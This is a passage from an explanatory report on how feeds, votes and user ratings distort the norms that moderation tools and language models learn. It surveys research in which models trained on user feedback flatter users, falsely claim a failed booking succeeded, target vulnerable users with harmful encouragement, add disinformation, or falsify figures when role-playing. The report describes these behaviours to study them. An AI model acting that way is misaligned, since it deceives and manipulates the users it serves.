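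Beliefs about political opponents did change as predicted. After the election, users with engagement-based feeds rated each party's dislike of the other about 3.5 to 4.5 points higher, out of 100, than users with reverse-chronological feeds did.

### Why other experiments disagree

A much larger experiment found small changes in how people felt about the other party. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a browser extension to alter what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the same election. Participants either kept the platforms' own ranking or got one of five alternatives:

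- Promote posts that software rated as compassionate, curious or well reasoned.
- Do the same, and also demote insults and outrage.
- Replace political posts with ones that challenge stereotypes of the two parties.
- Replace political posts with ones likely to interest both parties.
- Add news from reliable sources.

Across all five alternative feeds, the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other party shrank by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, partly because people felt less warmly towards their own. Time on X rose by about 20 seconds a day, while time on Facebook and Reddit fell by similar amounts. The closest question to one about norms was how much others supported political violence, and the alternative feeds had no detectable effect on the answers.

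On X, the existing algorithm changed political opinions but not feelings about the parties. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithm moved users' views on policy and current events 0.12 SD in a conservative direction. For example, 25% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching from the algorithm to the chronological feed had no significant effect on users' views.

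In *Toxic content and user engagement on social media*, George Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues made a more drastic change and hid toxic posts from people's feeds. According to the Bluesky researchers, this experiment reduced users' engagement with toxic content.

These results are easier to reconcile because the experiments changed feeds by very different amounts. If 10% of the posts in a feed are toxic, a 15% relative increase, as in the Bluesky engagement feed, raises the share to only 11.5%. Hiding toxic posts brings the share close to zero and also prevents people from replying to them. Some of the drop in toxic engagement is therefore automatic and doesn't show that anyone learned a different norm. Posts that people write without being provoked would be better evidence of a learned norm.

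The experiments also measured different things. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that party loyalties and feelings about the parties are harder to shift in a few weeks than opinions about current events, which would explain why X's algorithm changed only those opinions. The alternative feeds of Stray and colleagues did change feelings about the parties, but most were designed to, and the study was large enough to detect a tiny effect. Behaviors differ too. Following an account takes one click and then affects the feed every day, while most people never engage with toxic posts, so it is not surprising that an experiment detected a change only in which accounts people followed.

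None of these experiments tested the fourth link, because each changed the feeds of scattered individuals while almost everyone they interacted with kept their old feeds. Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform changed its ranking for everyone, because less polarized users would share less polarizing posts and popular accounts would adapt to the new incentives. This is plausible, but their design couldn't test it.

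### Why a reverse-chronological feed is not a clean baseline

Posts from reverse-chronological feeds may not show developers what a group was like without the algorithm, because people may follow accounts that the ranking has shown them. This was already a concern with the chronological feeds in the Twitter audit, and Gauthier and colleagues provide direct evidence for it. In their experiment, 11.7% of the people who switched to the algorithm followed conservative accounts at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those who switched were especially likely to follow conservative activists.

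The researchers then compared what both groups would see in a chronological feed. Conservative accounts supplied about 15% of the posts for people who had never left that feed, and about 24% for those who had spent seven weeks with the algorithm. A developer who switched off the ranking and collected the posts in the second group's feeds would mistake the 24% for what people see on X without the algorithm's influence.

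This would also explain why switching the algorithm off did so little, since people kept following the accounts they had found through it. The explanation isn't certain, because people who had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment may differ from other users in ways that make them react more strongly, although differences in age, education and other recorded characteristics didn't account for the result. The feed comparison also includes only the 599 participants who supplied their feeds at the end.

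The same reasoning applies to an experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election, which replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one and found no effect on political attitudes. If the ranking had already shaped people's follows and opinions, removing it for a few months might change little. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* also points out that during the experiment, after the election, Facebook made temporary emergency changes to its ranking that reduced misinformation, so comparing the two feeds doesn't show what its usual ranking did.

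The reverse-chronological feed in the Bluesky experiment avoided the problem of follows by sampling from the whole platform. But a random sample of posts still overrepresents prolific posters. The researchers distinguished between representing posts and representing users, and designed the diversified feed to come closer to representing users. As an unintended effect, it contained slightly less constructive content than the engagement feed, partly because demoting prolific accounts also demoted people who write a lot of reasoned political commentary. Every feed gives some members more influence than others, so developers have to say which feed they use as the baseline and why.

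### What developers can do

Researchers can use older data, since posts from before a platform introduced ranking can't reflect its influence. Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016, for instance, so earlier posts are free of ranking's effects. But much else has changed since then, including who uses the platform. During the Bluesky experiment, activity on the platform grew more than tenfold. In a sample of 2,862 active accounts, those that had joined since September 2024 expressed more moral outrage on average than older accounts (0.27 compared with 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1), though they were no more toxic. Outrage on Bluesky could therefore have risen even if nobody's behavior changed. Following the same accounts over time would distinguish changes in people from changes in membership, but it wouldn't show whether the feed or an outside event, such as an election, had changed them.

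Randomly assigning feeds can isolate the effect of the feed, and it works best on people without a history on the platform. A platform could assign new members to different feeds on their first day and keep them there for several months, since users take about three months to adjust to a new ranking, according to industry experience cited by Stray and colleagues. To test the whole feedback loop, the platform would have to assign each forum a single feed, so that members also read posts by others who had the same feed. The developers should then ask members what they find acceptable and what they think others find acceptable, and measure separately what they write. All three measures are necessary because, in the Bluesky experiment, opinions and beliefs about others changed without a detectable change in conduct.

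**Model the change.** If developers know how strongly people respond to what they see, they can work backwards from the present. Rearranging the earlier formula for a forum that has settled down gives:

$$h_0 = \frac{h - w\,s}{1-w}$$

In the example, 14.7% of posts and 25.6% of what members saw were hostile. With the correct weight of 0.3, the formula recovers the original 10%. If the developers assumed a weight of 0.2, they would get 12%, and if they assumed 0.4, they would get 7.4%. None of the experiments above estimates this weight for hostile posts, and the Bluesky results leave even its sign uncertain.

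Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose a more general method in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They train a model on users' past interactions to predict how their preferences would change under a ranking that nobody has deployed yet. The designers then choose which changes count as safe, such as those that would happen without the system's interference, and penalize rankings that cause other changes. This worked in simulations, where the researchers knew the users' true preferences. On a real platform, they would have to separate what people want from how they act, which is difficult. They would also need to estimate how people would change without the system's interference, and platforms lack that baseline.

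### Which moment's norm to respect

Even with a complete record of how a norm had changed, the developers of the moderation tool would still have to choose which version to use. The current norm is the right one for predicting what members will write next month, whatever produced it. But the tool needs a prescriptive norm, and for that the developers could use the norm members hold today, the one they held before the ranking, or the one they would hold under some other feed.

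The earliest answer has no special authority. People learned norms from one another long before feeds existed, and a forum's founders may have tolerated abuse that later members were right to reject. Users of the Bluesky engagement feed may have become stricter because they saw more of what toxic posts are like. If so, their new opinion is arguably better informed than the old one, even though an algorithm caused the change.

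Members may have come to accept insults because they wrongly believe that most others do, which is how pluralistic ignorance could turn into real agreement. Developers could test for this by telling a randomly chosen half of survey respondents how many members post insults and how many approve of them. If those respondents then judge insults more harshly than the rest, some of the current tolerance depends on the mistaken belief, and developers have good reason to prefer the corrected answers. If the two groups answer alike, the change may have become part of what members think, and discarding it would mean overruling their current views in favor of their past ones.

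Once the tool starts removing posts, it will also become part of the feedback loop. Members will see fewer insults, so they may conclude that hardly anyone tolerates them and report stricter views in the next survey. If the developers then make the tool stricter to match, they will partly be responding to the effects of its earlier removals. To detect this, they need to survey members before the launch and leave some randomly chosen forums without the tool.

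## Training language models on popular posts and user ratings

The developers of the moderation tool would probably build it on a language model that has already learned about norms from platform data. That data may include posts in the model's training text, Reddit votes that researchers turned into labels, or users' ratings of a chatbot's answers. It is hard to remove any one of these influences from a finished model, so developers have to make most corrections before or during training.

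### What popular posts do to a model

Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, tested whether popular posts damage a language model. From a million public posts on X, they made two sets of 1.22 million tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word). One set contained posts of under 30 tokens with more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes, and the other contained posts of over 100 tokens with no reactions. The researchers gave four small open models extra training on one set or the other, followed by a short round of instruction tuning, which teaches a model to respond to requests. In a second version, another language model sorted the posts by quality instead, marking clickbait, unsupported claims and similar posts as junk.

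All four models reasoned worse after training on the popular posts than after training on the unpopular ones. On grade-school science questions that called for step-by-step reasoning, Llama 3 8B scored 57.2% after the popular posts, compared with 72.1% after the unpopular ones, and the other three models lost about 4 to 7 points. Sorting posts by quality instead of popularity made less difference, with Llama losing about 9 points and the others less than 3.

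But the popular posts were also short, and any extra training can disturb a model. Xing and colleagues therefore trained Llama on two more sets of the same size, one of ordinary web pages and one of posts chosen at random:

| Extra training text | Reasoning | Finding facts in long texts | Risk score on harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
| Long posts that drew no reaction | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
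| Ordinary web pages | 66.6 | 90.3 | 75.2 |
| Random posts | 66.8 | 76.4 | 83.1 |
| Short, popular posts | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |

A higher risk score means the model complied more with harmful instructions. Training on random posts damaged reasoning about half as much as training on the short, popular ones, and did more than three quarters as much damage on the other two tests. Much of the harm therefore seems to come from training on any posts from X, popular or not.

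To separate popularity from length, the researchers also sorted posts by each one alone. Popular posts lowered the reasoning score by 16.6 points compared with unpopular ones, while short posts lowered it by 10.0 points compared with long ones. Length had the larger effect on harmful requests, where short posts raised the risk score by 28.6 points and popular posts raised it by 6.4. Popularity therefore has its own effect, mainly on reasoning, and removing popular posts would probably make a model only slightly safer.

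The study's most striking result was Llama's psychopathy score on a multiple-choice test of "dark traits", which asks how a model would act in everyday situations. The score was 2.2 out of 100 before any extra training, 39.7 after training on long posts that nobody reacted to, and 75.7 after training on popular posts. The unpopular posts therefore account for about half of the rise. Training on popular posts didn't make every model choose callous answers. The smallest model's score rose from 4.4 to 12.2, and the other two stayed below 3.

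The damage was hard to undo. The researchers gave the affected Llama model ten times as much instruction tuning, using nearly five times as many tokens as the posts contained, but it still trailed the original by 17.3 points on reasoning and 9 points on long texts. More training on clean web text helped less. A lower learning rate, which makes each training step smaller, prevented much of the damage, but the model also learned less from the posts.

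None of these tests measured the models' judgments of what people find acceptable, so the study can't show that popular posts teach a model the wrong norms. But the short, popular posts did score higher for anger (0.016 compared with 0.003, on a scale from 0 to 1) and for negative sentiment (0.175 compared with 0.058). A model that learns to predict such posts learns to overestimate how often most people write this way, which might teach it the wrong norms.

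### Filtering and reweighting the text

The simplest correction is to leave some posts out of the training data. Removing those with more than 500 reactions would discard only 2.8% of the posts that Xing and colleagues collected, but it would probably help little, because the random posts were already about 97% unpopular and still did considerable harm. Removing posts of 30 tokens or fewer would discard half of all posts and 27% of the tokens. This is a serious loss for a model that needs to learn norms, because people often express approval or rebuke someone in a few words.

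Developers could instead remove text that software rates as toxic. Such software tends to misread dialects, since a word that is an insult in one community may be a friendly greeting in another. Suppose 50,000 of a million posts are in a minority dialect, and a filter removes 30% of those but only 4% of the rest. The dialect's share of the text falls from 5% to 3.7%. The remaining dialect posts are also unrepresentative, because the filter has kept the ones that sound most like everyone else's.

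Minority views can disappear in the same way. People who describe being abused in the street often have to quote the abuse, so a filter that looks for slurs may delete their descriptions along with the attacks. If the filter removes every insult, the training data also won't include people objecting to insults. For the moderation tool, it would be better to keep hostile exchanges and label who objected to what, but people would have to check a large sample of those labels.

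Filters that judge quality make mistakes too. In the second version of the experiment, the model's labels matched three human annotators' labels in 76% of cases. The annotators were researchers using the same written criteria, so this figure doesn't show whether people from other backgrounds would have called the same posts junk.

Reweighting keeps all the text but counts some of it less. The earlier weights for posting rate and exposure would be ideal, but text collected from the web often lacks reliable information about either. Giving unpopular posts more weight is a crude substitute, since some are unpopular because they are advertisements or spam, and the model would learn more from those. It can also give more weight to duplicated text. Among the long posts that drew no reaction, 14.1% were exact duplicates, compared with 5.1% of the short, popular ones.

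### Votes and verdicts as moral labels

Researchers have also used Reddit as a source of moral judgments. *Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) draws on a forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other members reply with a standard abbreviation for their verdict, such as "YTA" if they blame the story's author. The researchers collected 32,766 stories and 626,714 verdicts, counting only comments that replied directly to the story. The labels are based on the verdicts people wrote and don't take upvotes into account.

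This difference matters because an upvote may mean that a comment is right, funny or useful, or that the voter agrees with it. A comment's score also hides disagreement. A comment with 60 upvotes and 50 downvotes scores 10, and one with 12 upvotes and no downvotes scores 12, though only the first divided its readers. Verdicts keep that information, and Lourie and colleagues used it to train models to predict how a community's judgments would divide, instead of only the most common judgment.

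The researchers also separated two kinds of uncertainty that most models confuse. A predicted 50% chance that people will blame a post's author may reflect a confident prediction that the community is evenly split, or an inability to predict which way a united community will go. They had the model predict a range of possible splits instead of a single percentage. People using the moderation tool should be cautious about enforcing any rule when the community is split, and need more data when the model can't predict its judgment.

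Verdicts still come from people who chose to comment and heard only one side of the story. In one portion of the data, 54.4% of verdicts blamed someone other than the author and 29.8% blamed the author alone. Authors choose which conflicts to describe and how to describe them, so these figures don't show that people are usually in the right.

The number of verdicts per story also varies widely. The median story had eight, while some had thousands. If five of eight people blame the author, the 95% confidence interval for the share of the whole community that would do so runs from about 31% to 86%, even if those eight were a random sample. Counting each verdict as a separate training example gave the most discussed stories the most influence, and made the model worse at predicting the forum's own judgments than counting each story once.

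The Stanford Human Preferences dataset relies on Reddit scores. It pairs two comments on the same question and treats the higher-scoring one as preferred, but only if it was posted later. This rule removes the head start that early comments get, but not the influence of visible scores. In Wu and Zhao's experiment, people chose differently once they saw which comments were popular. Researchers also can't tell from the dataset whether voters preferred a comment because it was kinder or because it was funnier.

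Delphi, a well-known early attempt to teach a model moral judgment, used labels from crowdworkers instead of votes. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) trained it on 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations. It labeled killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. On new situations, it predicted the correct judgment 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, then a leading language model. But the test situations came from the same collection as the training data, so the 92.8% measures agreement with that collection, not with the public.

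*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) criticized Delphi on this point. To learn moral judgments from examples, a model needs a representative sample of situations that call for such judgments, and the paper doubted that anyone could determine what that sample would look like. It also found that the data mixed different kinds of judgment. Delphi labeled drinking soy milk with a soy allergy "bad", which is medical advice, and responded "you shouldn't" to drinking coffee as a Mormon, which is a religious rule. A model that treats both as moral norms might scold people for having an allergy.

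### The price of a representative sample

The natural correction for votes is to ask a random sample of the relevant group, but this is expensive. With 100 judgments per story, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points when opinion is evenly divided. Collecting that many for every story in *Scruples* would take almost 3.3 million judgments, more than five times as many as the forum supplied for free. Developers could reduce the cost by asking people about a few hundred stories and using a model to predict the answers for the rest, as with the survey of forum comments.

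Quality control can also undo the benefit of a representative sample. For a second dataset of 10,000 pairs of actions, Lourie and colleagues had five crowdworkers decide which action in each pair was less ethical. They first screened workers with a method that infers reliability from how well people agree with one another. This catches workers who click at random, but someone from a culture with different norms may also look unreliable. Questions with obvious factual answers would be a safer way to catch careless workers.

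Even a representative sample reflects a particular population, and Lourie and colleagues warn that one community's norms may be inappropriate for another. A group that makes up 10% of a country will supply about 10 of 100 judgments, and a majority vote will discard its view when most others disagree. Keeping the full distribution of judgments avoids this, but a moderation tool must still either remove a comment or leave it up.

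### How a thumbs-up rewards flattery

Chatbot users can often rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and developers can train a model to get better ratings. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fueling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

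The update had added a reward for thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been holding flattery in check. Suppose someone asks about a poor business plan. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and gets a thumbs-up from 30% of users, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and gets a thumbs-up from 70%. If ratings have a weight of w and the main reward has the rest:

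$$\text{total} = (1-w) \times \text{main reward} + w \times \text{share of thumbs-up}$$

When user ratings have a weight of w = 0.2, the honest answer scores 0.70 and the flattering one scores 0.62. At w = 0.5, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.65 to 0.55. The two scores are equal at w = 1/3, so a modest increase in the weight of user ratings can reverse which answer the training favors.

OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Such tests use thumbs-up ratings, choices between two answers and patterns of use, so this one probably shared the bias of the new reward. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. The company changed several things at once, so its account can't show how much of the problem came from the ratings alone.

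Controlled experiments can isolate the effect of ratings, but so far they have mainly used simulated people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B to earn positive ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when told about it. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

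In another setting, people talked to the chatbot as they would to a therapist. Only 2% of them rewarded it for encouraging harmful habits such as drug abuse, but it learned to recognize those users and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity showed no difference from the original model. An average rating might not reveal the problem either, because if the share of positive ratings from that 2% rose from 20% to 90%, the overall share would rise by only 1.4 percentage points.

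The simulated users reacted far more predictably than real people would, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that one of their four settings was unrealistic. But their argument requires only that a small minority of real users reward bad advice, which is easy to believe. They also identify a danger that is greater with chatbot ratings than with likes on posts, because a chatbot can adapt each answer to the person who will rate it.

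### Models trained to win an audience

A business or campaign may train a model to win customers or voters, without asking anyone to rate its answers. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, simulated this with two small models that wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. A simulated audience of 20 characters chose between two versions of each message. The researchers then trained the models on the winning versions and, in the method shown here, on the audience's reasons as well. Another model checked how often the messages contained harmful content:

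| Harmful content | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Disinformation in election messages | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Populist rhetoric in election messages | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Encouraging harmful behavior in posts | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

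Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. The paper's headline figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, refers to Qwen's rise from 1.7% to 4.8%, so more than 95% of its posts still passed the check. Llama's posts became more popular while their rate of disinformation fell, so a model can become more popular without spreading more disinformation. The errors could also be small, as when one post reported 80 deaths in a bombing and the source article said at least 78.

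El and Zou tested the gain in appeal on real people only for Llama's sales pitches, where participants chose the trained model's version in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. There is less evidence that real audiences would also reward the political messages. If they did, models could learn from audience reactions, much as people who post online learn from likes to express outrage. Later systems would then infer norms from a record that includes the models' posts, which may express views that no person holds.

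### Delayed ratings and written principles

*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a forum post that quotes OpenAI's first statement, reports that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A chatbot could ask for a rating later, when the user knows how things turned out. Someone whose chatbot falsely claimed to have booked a flight would find out by the time they got to the airport, and someone who had followed flattering business advice might have lost money.

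Delayed ratings take longer to collect, and fewer people give them, perhaps mainly those with the best or worst results. These people may have forgotten the conversation, or may judge the advice by a result that depended on luck. Delayed ratings can also reward a model for influencing what the user believes by the time they rate it. Williams and colleagues expect manipulation to become more effective as training over long periods improves, though their attempts at longer conversations were too unstable to test this.

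A developer could collect more reflective ratings by showing users a frank answer beside a flattering one and asking which they would want a friend to receive. This takes users more effort than clicking a thumbs-up, and they may choose the answer that makes them look sensible. Developers could also use paid raters. A model usually has no information about the person who will rate it, so it can't exploit that person's particular weaknesses, but paid raters also know less than the user about whether the advice fits.

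Written principles can rule out some answers no matter how users rate them. Williams and colleagues used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, and in one version that model followed a list of principles. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from lying about reservations, but the chatbot learned to talk people out of the trip instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather. The second model was worse at detecting this kind of harm. Adding ordinary safety data didn't solve the problem either, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data.

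OpenAI's experience also shows that writing a principle down isn't enough. Its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, already discouraged flattery when the company released the update. Developers need a test for each principle and the willingness to delay a release that fails it, even if users like the new model.

Principles also raise the charge of paternalism again, because users who disagree with them can no longer change the model through their ratings. The charge is weak against a rule such as "do not claim that a failed booking succeeded", which hardly any user who knew the facts would reject. For a rule about crude jokes, a survey of the system's future users would be a better guide.

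## Testing an inferred norm before relying on it

The developers of the moderation tool may now have a model that estimates what members find acceptable, but every correction used to build it relies on an assumption that could be wrong. Four checks can expose many such errors before the tool removes any comments. Simulation comes first because it takes little effort and because a learner that fails on simulated users is unlikely to succeed with real ones.

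### Recovering a known norm from simulated users

The developers invent some members, decide what each one values and generate posts from those values. The learner sees only the posts. For example, the earlier writer dislikes hostility (v = −1) but is hostile 62% of the time because of likes. A learner with the corrected human model should recover v = −1.

That mostly tests the code, because the simulated writer behaves exactly as the learner's model assumes. A harder test breaks an assumption, for example by having replies and shares bring the writer 1 more point that is missing from the learner's model. The writer is then hostile 82% of the time, and the learner estimates v at 0, which would mean indifference. Repeating this with smaller and larger violations shows how fast the error grows, including where the conditions for the theoretical error bounds fail.

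In some of the simulated forums, most members should approve of insults, because otherwise a learner that always predicts disapproval would pass. The simulation should also resemble the place where the tool will be used. Hong and colleagues point out that some environments greatly amplify small differences between inferred and true values, so even a small error can lead to bad results there. A tool that slightly overestimates people's dislike of swearing might do no harm on a gardening forum but silence half the members of a football forum.

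### Predicting a survey the learner has not seen

Next, the developers ask a random sample of real members, including silent ones, to judge some comments, and withhold the answers from the learner until it has made its predictions. A published survey is less suitable because a language model may have been trained on its results. The developers should also run their own survey during the months the log covers, since the Bluesky experiment suggests that a feed can change what people find acceptable.

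The people surveyed and the learner have to answer the same question. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) asked six language models about someone who witnesses a crime. When asked whether it is right to report the crime, every model had a median "yes" rate above 90%. When asked whether people do report it, the models said "yes" much less often, and the rate fell as the criminal became a closer friend or relative. A developer who compared the second set of answers with a survey about what is right would mistake the difference between the questions for errors in the models.

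A high score can also mean little. If members find 90% of comments acceptable, a learner that classifies 88% correctly does worse than a program that accepts everything. The developers should therefore report results separately for comments that members disagree about, because those are where the learner's accuracy matters.

### Comparing platforms with different incentives

If the corrections work, the learner should reach the same estimate of what a person approves of from their posts on either of two sites. The same writer would be hostile much less often on an otherwise identical site without likes, but the learner should infer −1 from the posts on each site. If it infers −1 from one site and 0 from the other, at least one correction is wrong.

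Comparing estimates of a norm from two sites only works if the developers follow the same people and ask about the same conduct. Members of a support group and members of a debating club may really disagree about insults, and then two different estimates would both be right. Agreement between the estimates is also weaker evidence than it looks, because writers on both sites communicate by text and may not notice when they hurt someone. A learner that ignores this will make the same mistake in both estimates.

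### Varying the assumptions and reporting a range

Some assumptions will survive the first three checks without anyone knowing whether they are true. For these, the developers can try every plausible value and report how far the answer moves. Suppose that hiding likes has fixed the writer's own approval of hostility minus the felt social cost at −1.5:

$$v - kc = -1.5, \qquad 0 \le kc \le 2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad -1.5 \le v \le 0.5$$

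The sign of v changes when the cost passes 1.5, so the developers can't tell from these data whether the writer approves of hostility. They need a survey to find out.

The data don't justify reporting the midpoint, −0.5, or a 75% chance that the writer disapproves. Three quarters of the range of costs gives a negative v, but this means a 75% chance only if every cost from 0 to 2 is equally likely, which the data don't show. The developers can still use the range to decide what to ask. They need to know only whether the cost is above or below 1.5. If interviews showed that it was at most 1, v would lie between −1.5 and −0.5 and would therefore be negative.

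Developers should vary uncertain assumptions together as well as one at a time. If hiding likes left the writer with up to 1 point of other rewards, the range widens to between −2.5 and 0.5.

### Language models that predict surveyed norms

Language models have already done surprisingly well on a version of the survey check. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 behaviors with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as crying on a bus or laughing at a job interview. In January 2023, 555 Americans each rated the appropriateness of 50 scenarios on a scale from 0 to 9, which gave about 40 ratings per scenario. The researchers then asked each model five times to estimate the average American rating, and compared how far the model's estimates typically were from the average with how far each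 participant's ratings were.

| Model | Average error, in points | Participants further from the average | The same, with the model's answers rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

The models' estimates accounted for 82% to 91% of the variation in average ratings between scenarios. The comparison with individuals somewhat favored the models, because they predicted an average while the people gave their own opinions. A follow-up, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (2026), removed that advantage by having 320 people estimate the averages too. Six models were still clearly more accurate than the average person.

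These results show that models can learn quite precisely what people find appropriate even from a record full of distortions, which counts against the most pessimistic view of online data. One likely reason is that people write about norms as well as following or breaking them. Advice columns, complaints and novels describe what happens to someone who shouts in church, so a model doesn't have to infer the norm from how often people shout. The studies didn't test this explanation, and the models had also been trained on human feedback and a great deal of text that no feed had ranked.

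The results are weaker evidence about the norms that platforms distort most, because none of the 15 situations was online. The models' accuracy about cursing on a bus may not extend to insults in a forum thread.

The models also tended to make the same mistakes, with errors correlating at 0.29 to 0.60 between pairs of models. Three of the four badly underrated reading in church, perhaps because they interpreted this as reading a novel rather than a hymn book. A developer therefore can't treat agreement between several models as independent confirmation. The follow-up found that averaging models' answers helped little, whereas averaging people's answers helped a lot because individuals err in different directions. Combining people's answers with models' answers worked best, which is a good reason to keep asking people even when a model already predicts well.

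### Other societies and contested questions

A model can estimate American norms accurately and still misjudge how norms differ elsewhere. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared four models' estimates with the survey in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025), in which 25,422 people in 90 societies rated 150 scenarios. Within a society, the models' estimates correlated with the ratings at 0.83 to 0.87 on average. For a single scenario compared across societies, the average correlation was only 0.23 to 0.33. Noise in the survey would have limited even a perfect predictor to about 0.90 on that comparison. The models also underestimated the size of the differences between societies by more than half.

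The two sets of correlations are compatible because most of the variation within one society also appears in the others. Nearly everyone rates talking at a party above fighting at a funeral. A model that gave the same answers for every country would look accurate within each country but capture none of the differences between countries.

The models distinguished societies fairly well on kissing and flirting, but hardly at all on talking or reading a newspaper. GPT-5's answers were closer to the society's average than those of 94% of respondents in one society, but only 5% in another. Asking in the local language helped a little, but no model reproduced the measured differences between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, whether asked in English or Arabic. The samples were mostly students, but a version of the test aimed at students gave almost the same result. Eriksson and colleagues also changed the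 question's wording and the response scale. The models still understated the differences between societies in all 12 combinations of model and prompt, so the conclusion passes the fourth check.

The models were also poor at recognizing how norms had changed. Asked about norms now and twenty years earlier, they got the direction of change right for 46% to 65% of scenarios. Always guessing "more permissive" would have been right for 56%, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than that.

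Errors can also consistently disfavor some groups. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a study that compared language models with 90,802 people in 48 countries. The models, mostly older ones such as GPT-4o, overestimated how much Westerners care about moral values and underestimated how much people elsewhere do, most of all in the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa.

When a question divides a society, an inferred norm needs to capture the spread of opinion as well as the average. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) found that models matched human judgments of real dilemmas when people largely agreed, but missed the spread of opinion when they didn't. How people respond to a violation also matters for a moderation tool. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) found that models overestimated how punitive observers are and how quick they are to intervene. A tool with that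 bias could correctly identify a comment that members dislike but wrongly predict that they want it removed.

### Knowing a norm and acting on it

A model that can predict a norm won't necessarily follow it. Häggström makes this objection in a blog post about the American study, *LLM knowledge of social norms* (2025), noting that people also break norms they know.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Principled Under Pressure*, measured the gap between what small open models judge a person in a scenario should do and what they choose to do when playing that person in a separate conversation. In one scenario, a hospital's average emergency wait is 38 minutes, and the hospital will get a bonus that pays for the employee's job if the figure is below 30. OLMo-3-7B judged that the employee should record the true figure, but when it played the employee, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 runs. The model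 acted against its own judgment in about one in five scenarios. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B also showed a gap, but Tulu 3, which another developer trained from the same starting weights, showed no detectable one. The later stages of training therefore seem to determine whether a model acts on its judgment.

Chatbots show a similar gap when they talk to the person they are judging. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026), models that had judged a user's action wrong when asked separately often didn't say so in their reply to the user. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that models endorsed users' actions too readily, even when a Reddit community had ruled against the user. The moderation tool's developers should therefore check which comments it removes, including when the author protests, as well as how it answers questions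 about norms.

### Signs of failure

Several kinds of failure leave signs that developers can look for before and after launch:

| Sign | Likely failure | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The estimate jumps when developers drop the most active accounts | The learner counts posts instead of people | Weight by posting rate |
| It jumps when they drop the newest accounts | Someone has created fake accounts, or the membership has changed | Verify a sample of accounts and follow the same members over time |
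| It shifts in the week the platform changes its ranking | The learner mistakes exposure for approval | Sample from the complete log |
| It changes sign when they leave out replies | The learner may have the wrong sign for replies | Ask people about posts they replied to |
| A new version predicts clicks better and survey answers worse | The learner fits behavior without finding the values behind it | Choose versions by the survey |
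| Groups that disagree in the survey get nearly the same estimate | The learner falls back on the majority view | Collect more answers from each group |
| Members' answers become stricter each time the tool does | The tool is helping to change the norm | Compare with forums that don't have the tool |

The size of a jump matters in the first row because dropping 1% of members can change the share of members who approve of something by only about 1 percentage point. Suppose a forum has 1,000 members and 1,000 posts. The ten most active members wrote 400 hostile posts, and the other members wrote 100 hostile posts and 500 civil ones. Dropping those ten members cuts the hostile share of posts from 50% to 17%, which is too large a change for that estimate to be measuring the share of members who approve of hostility.

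### The danger of learning people's weaknesses

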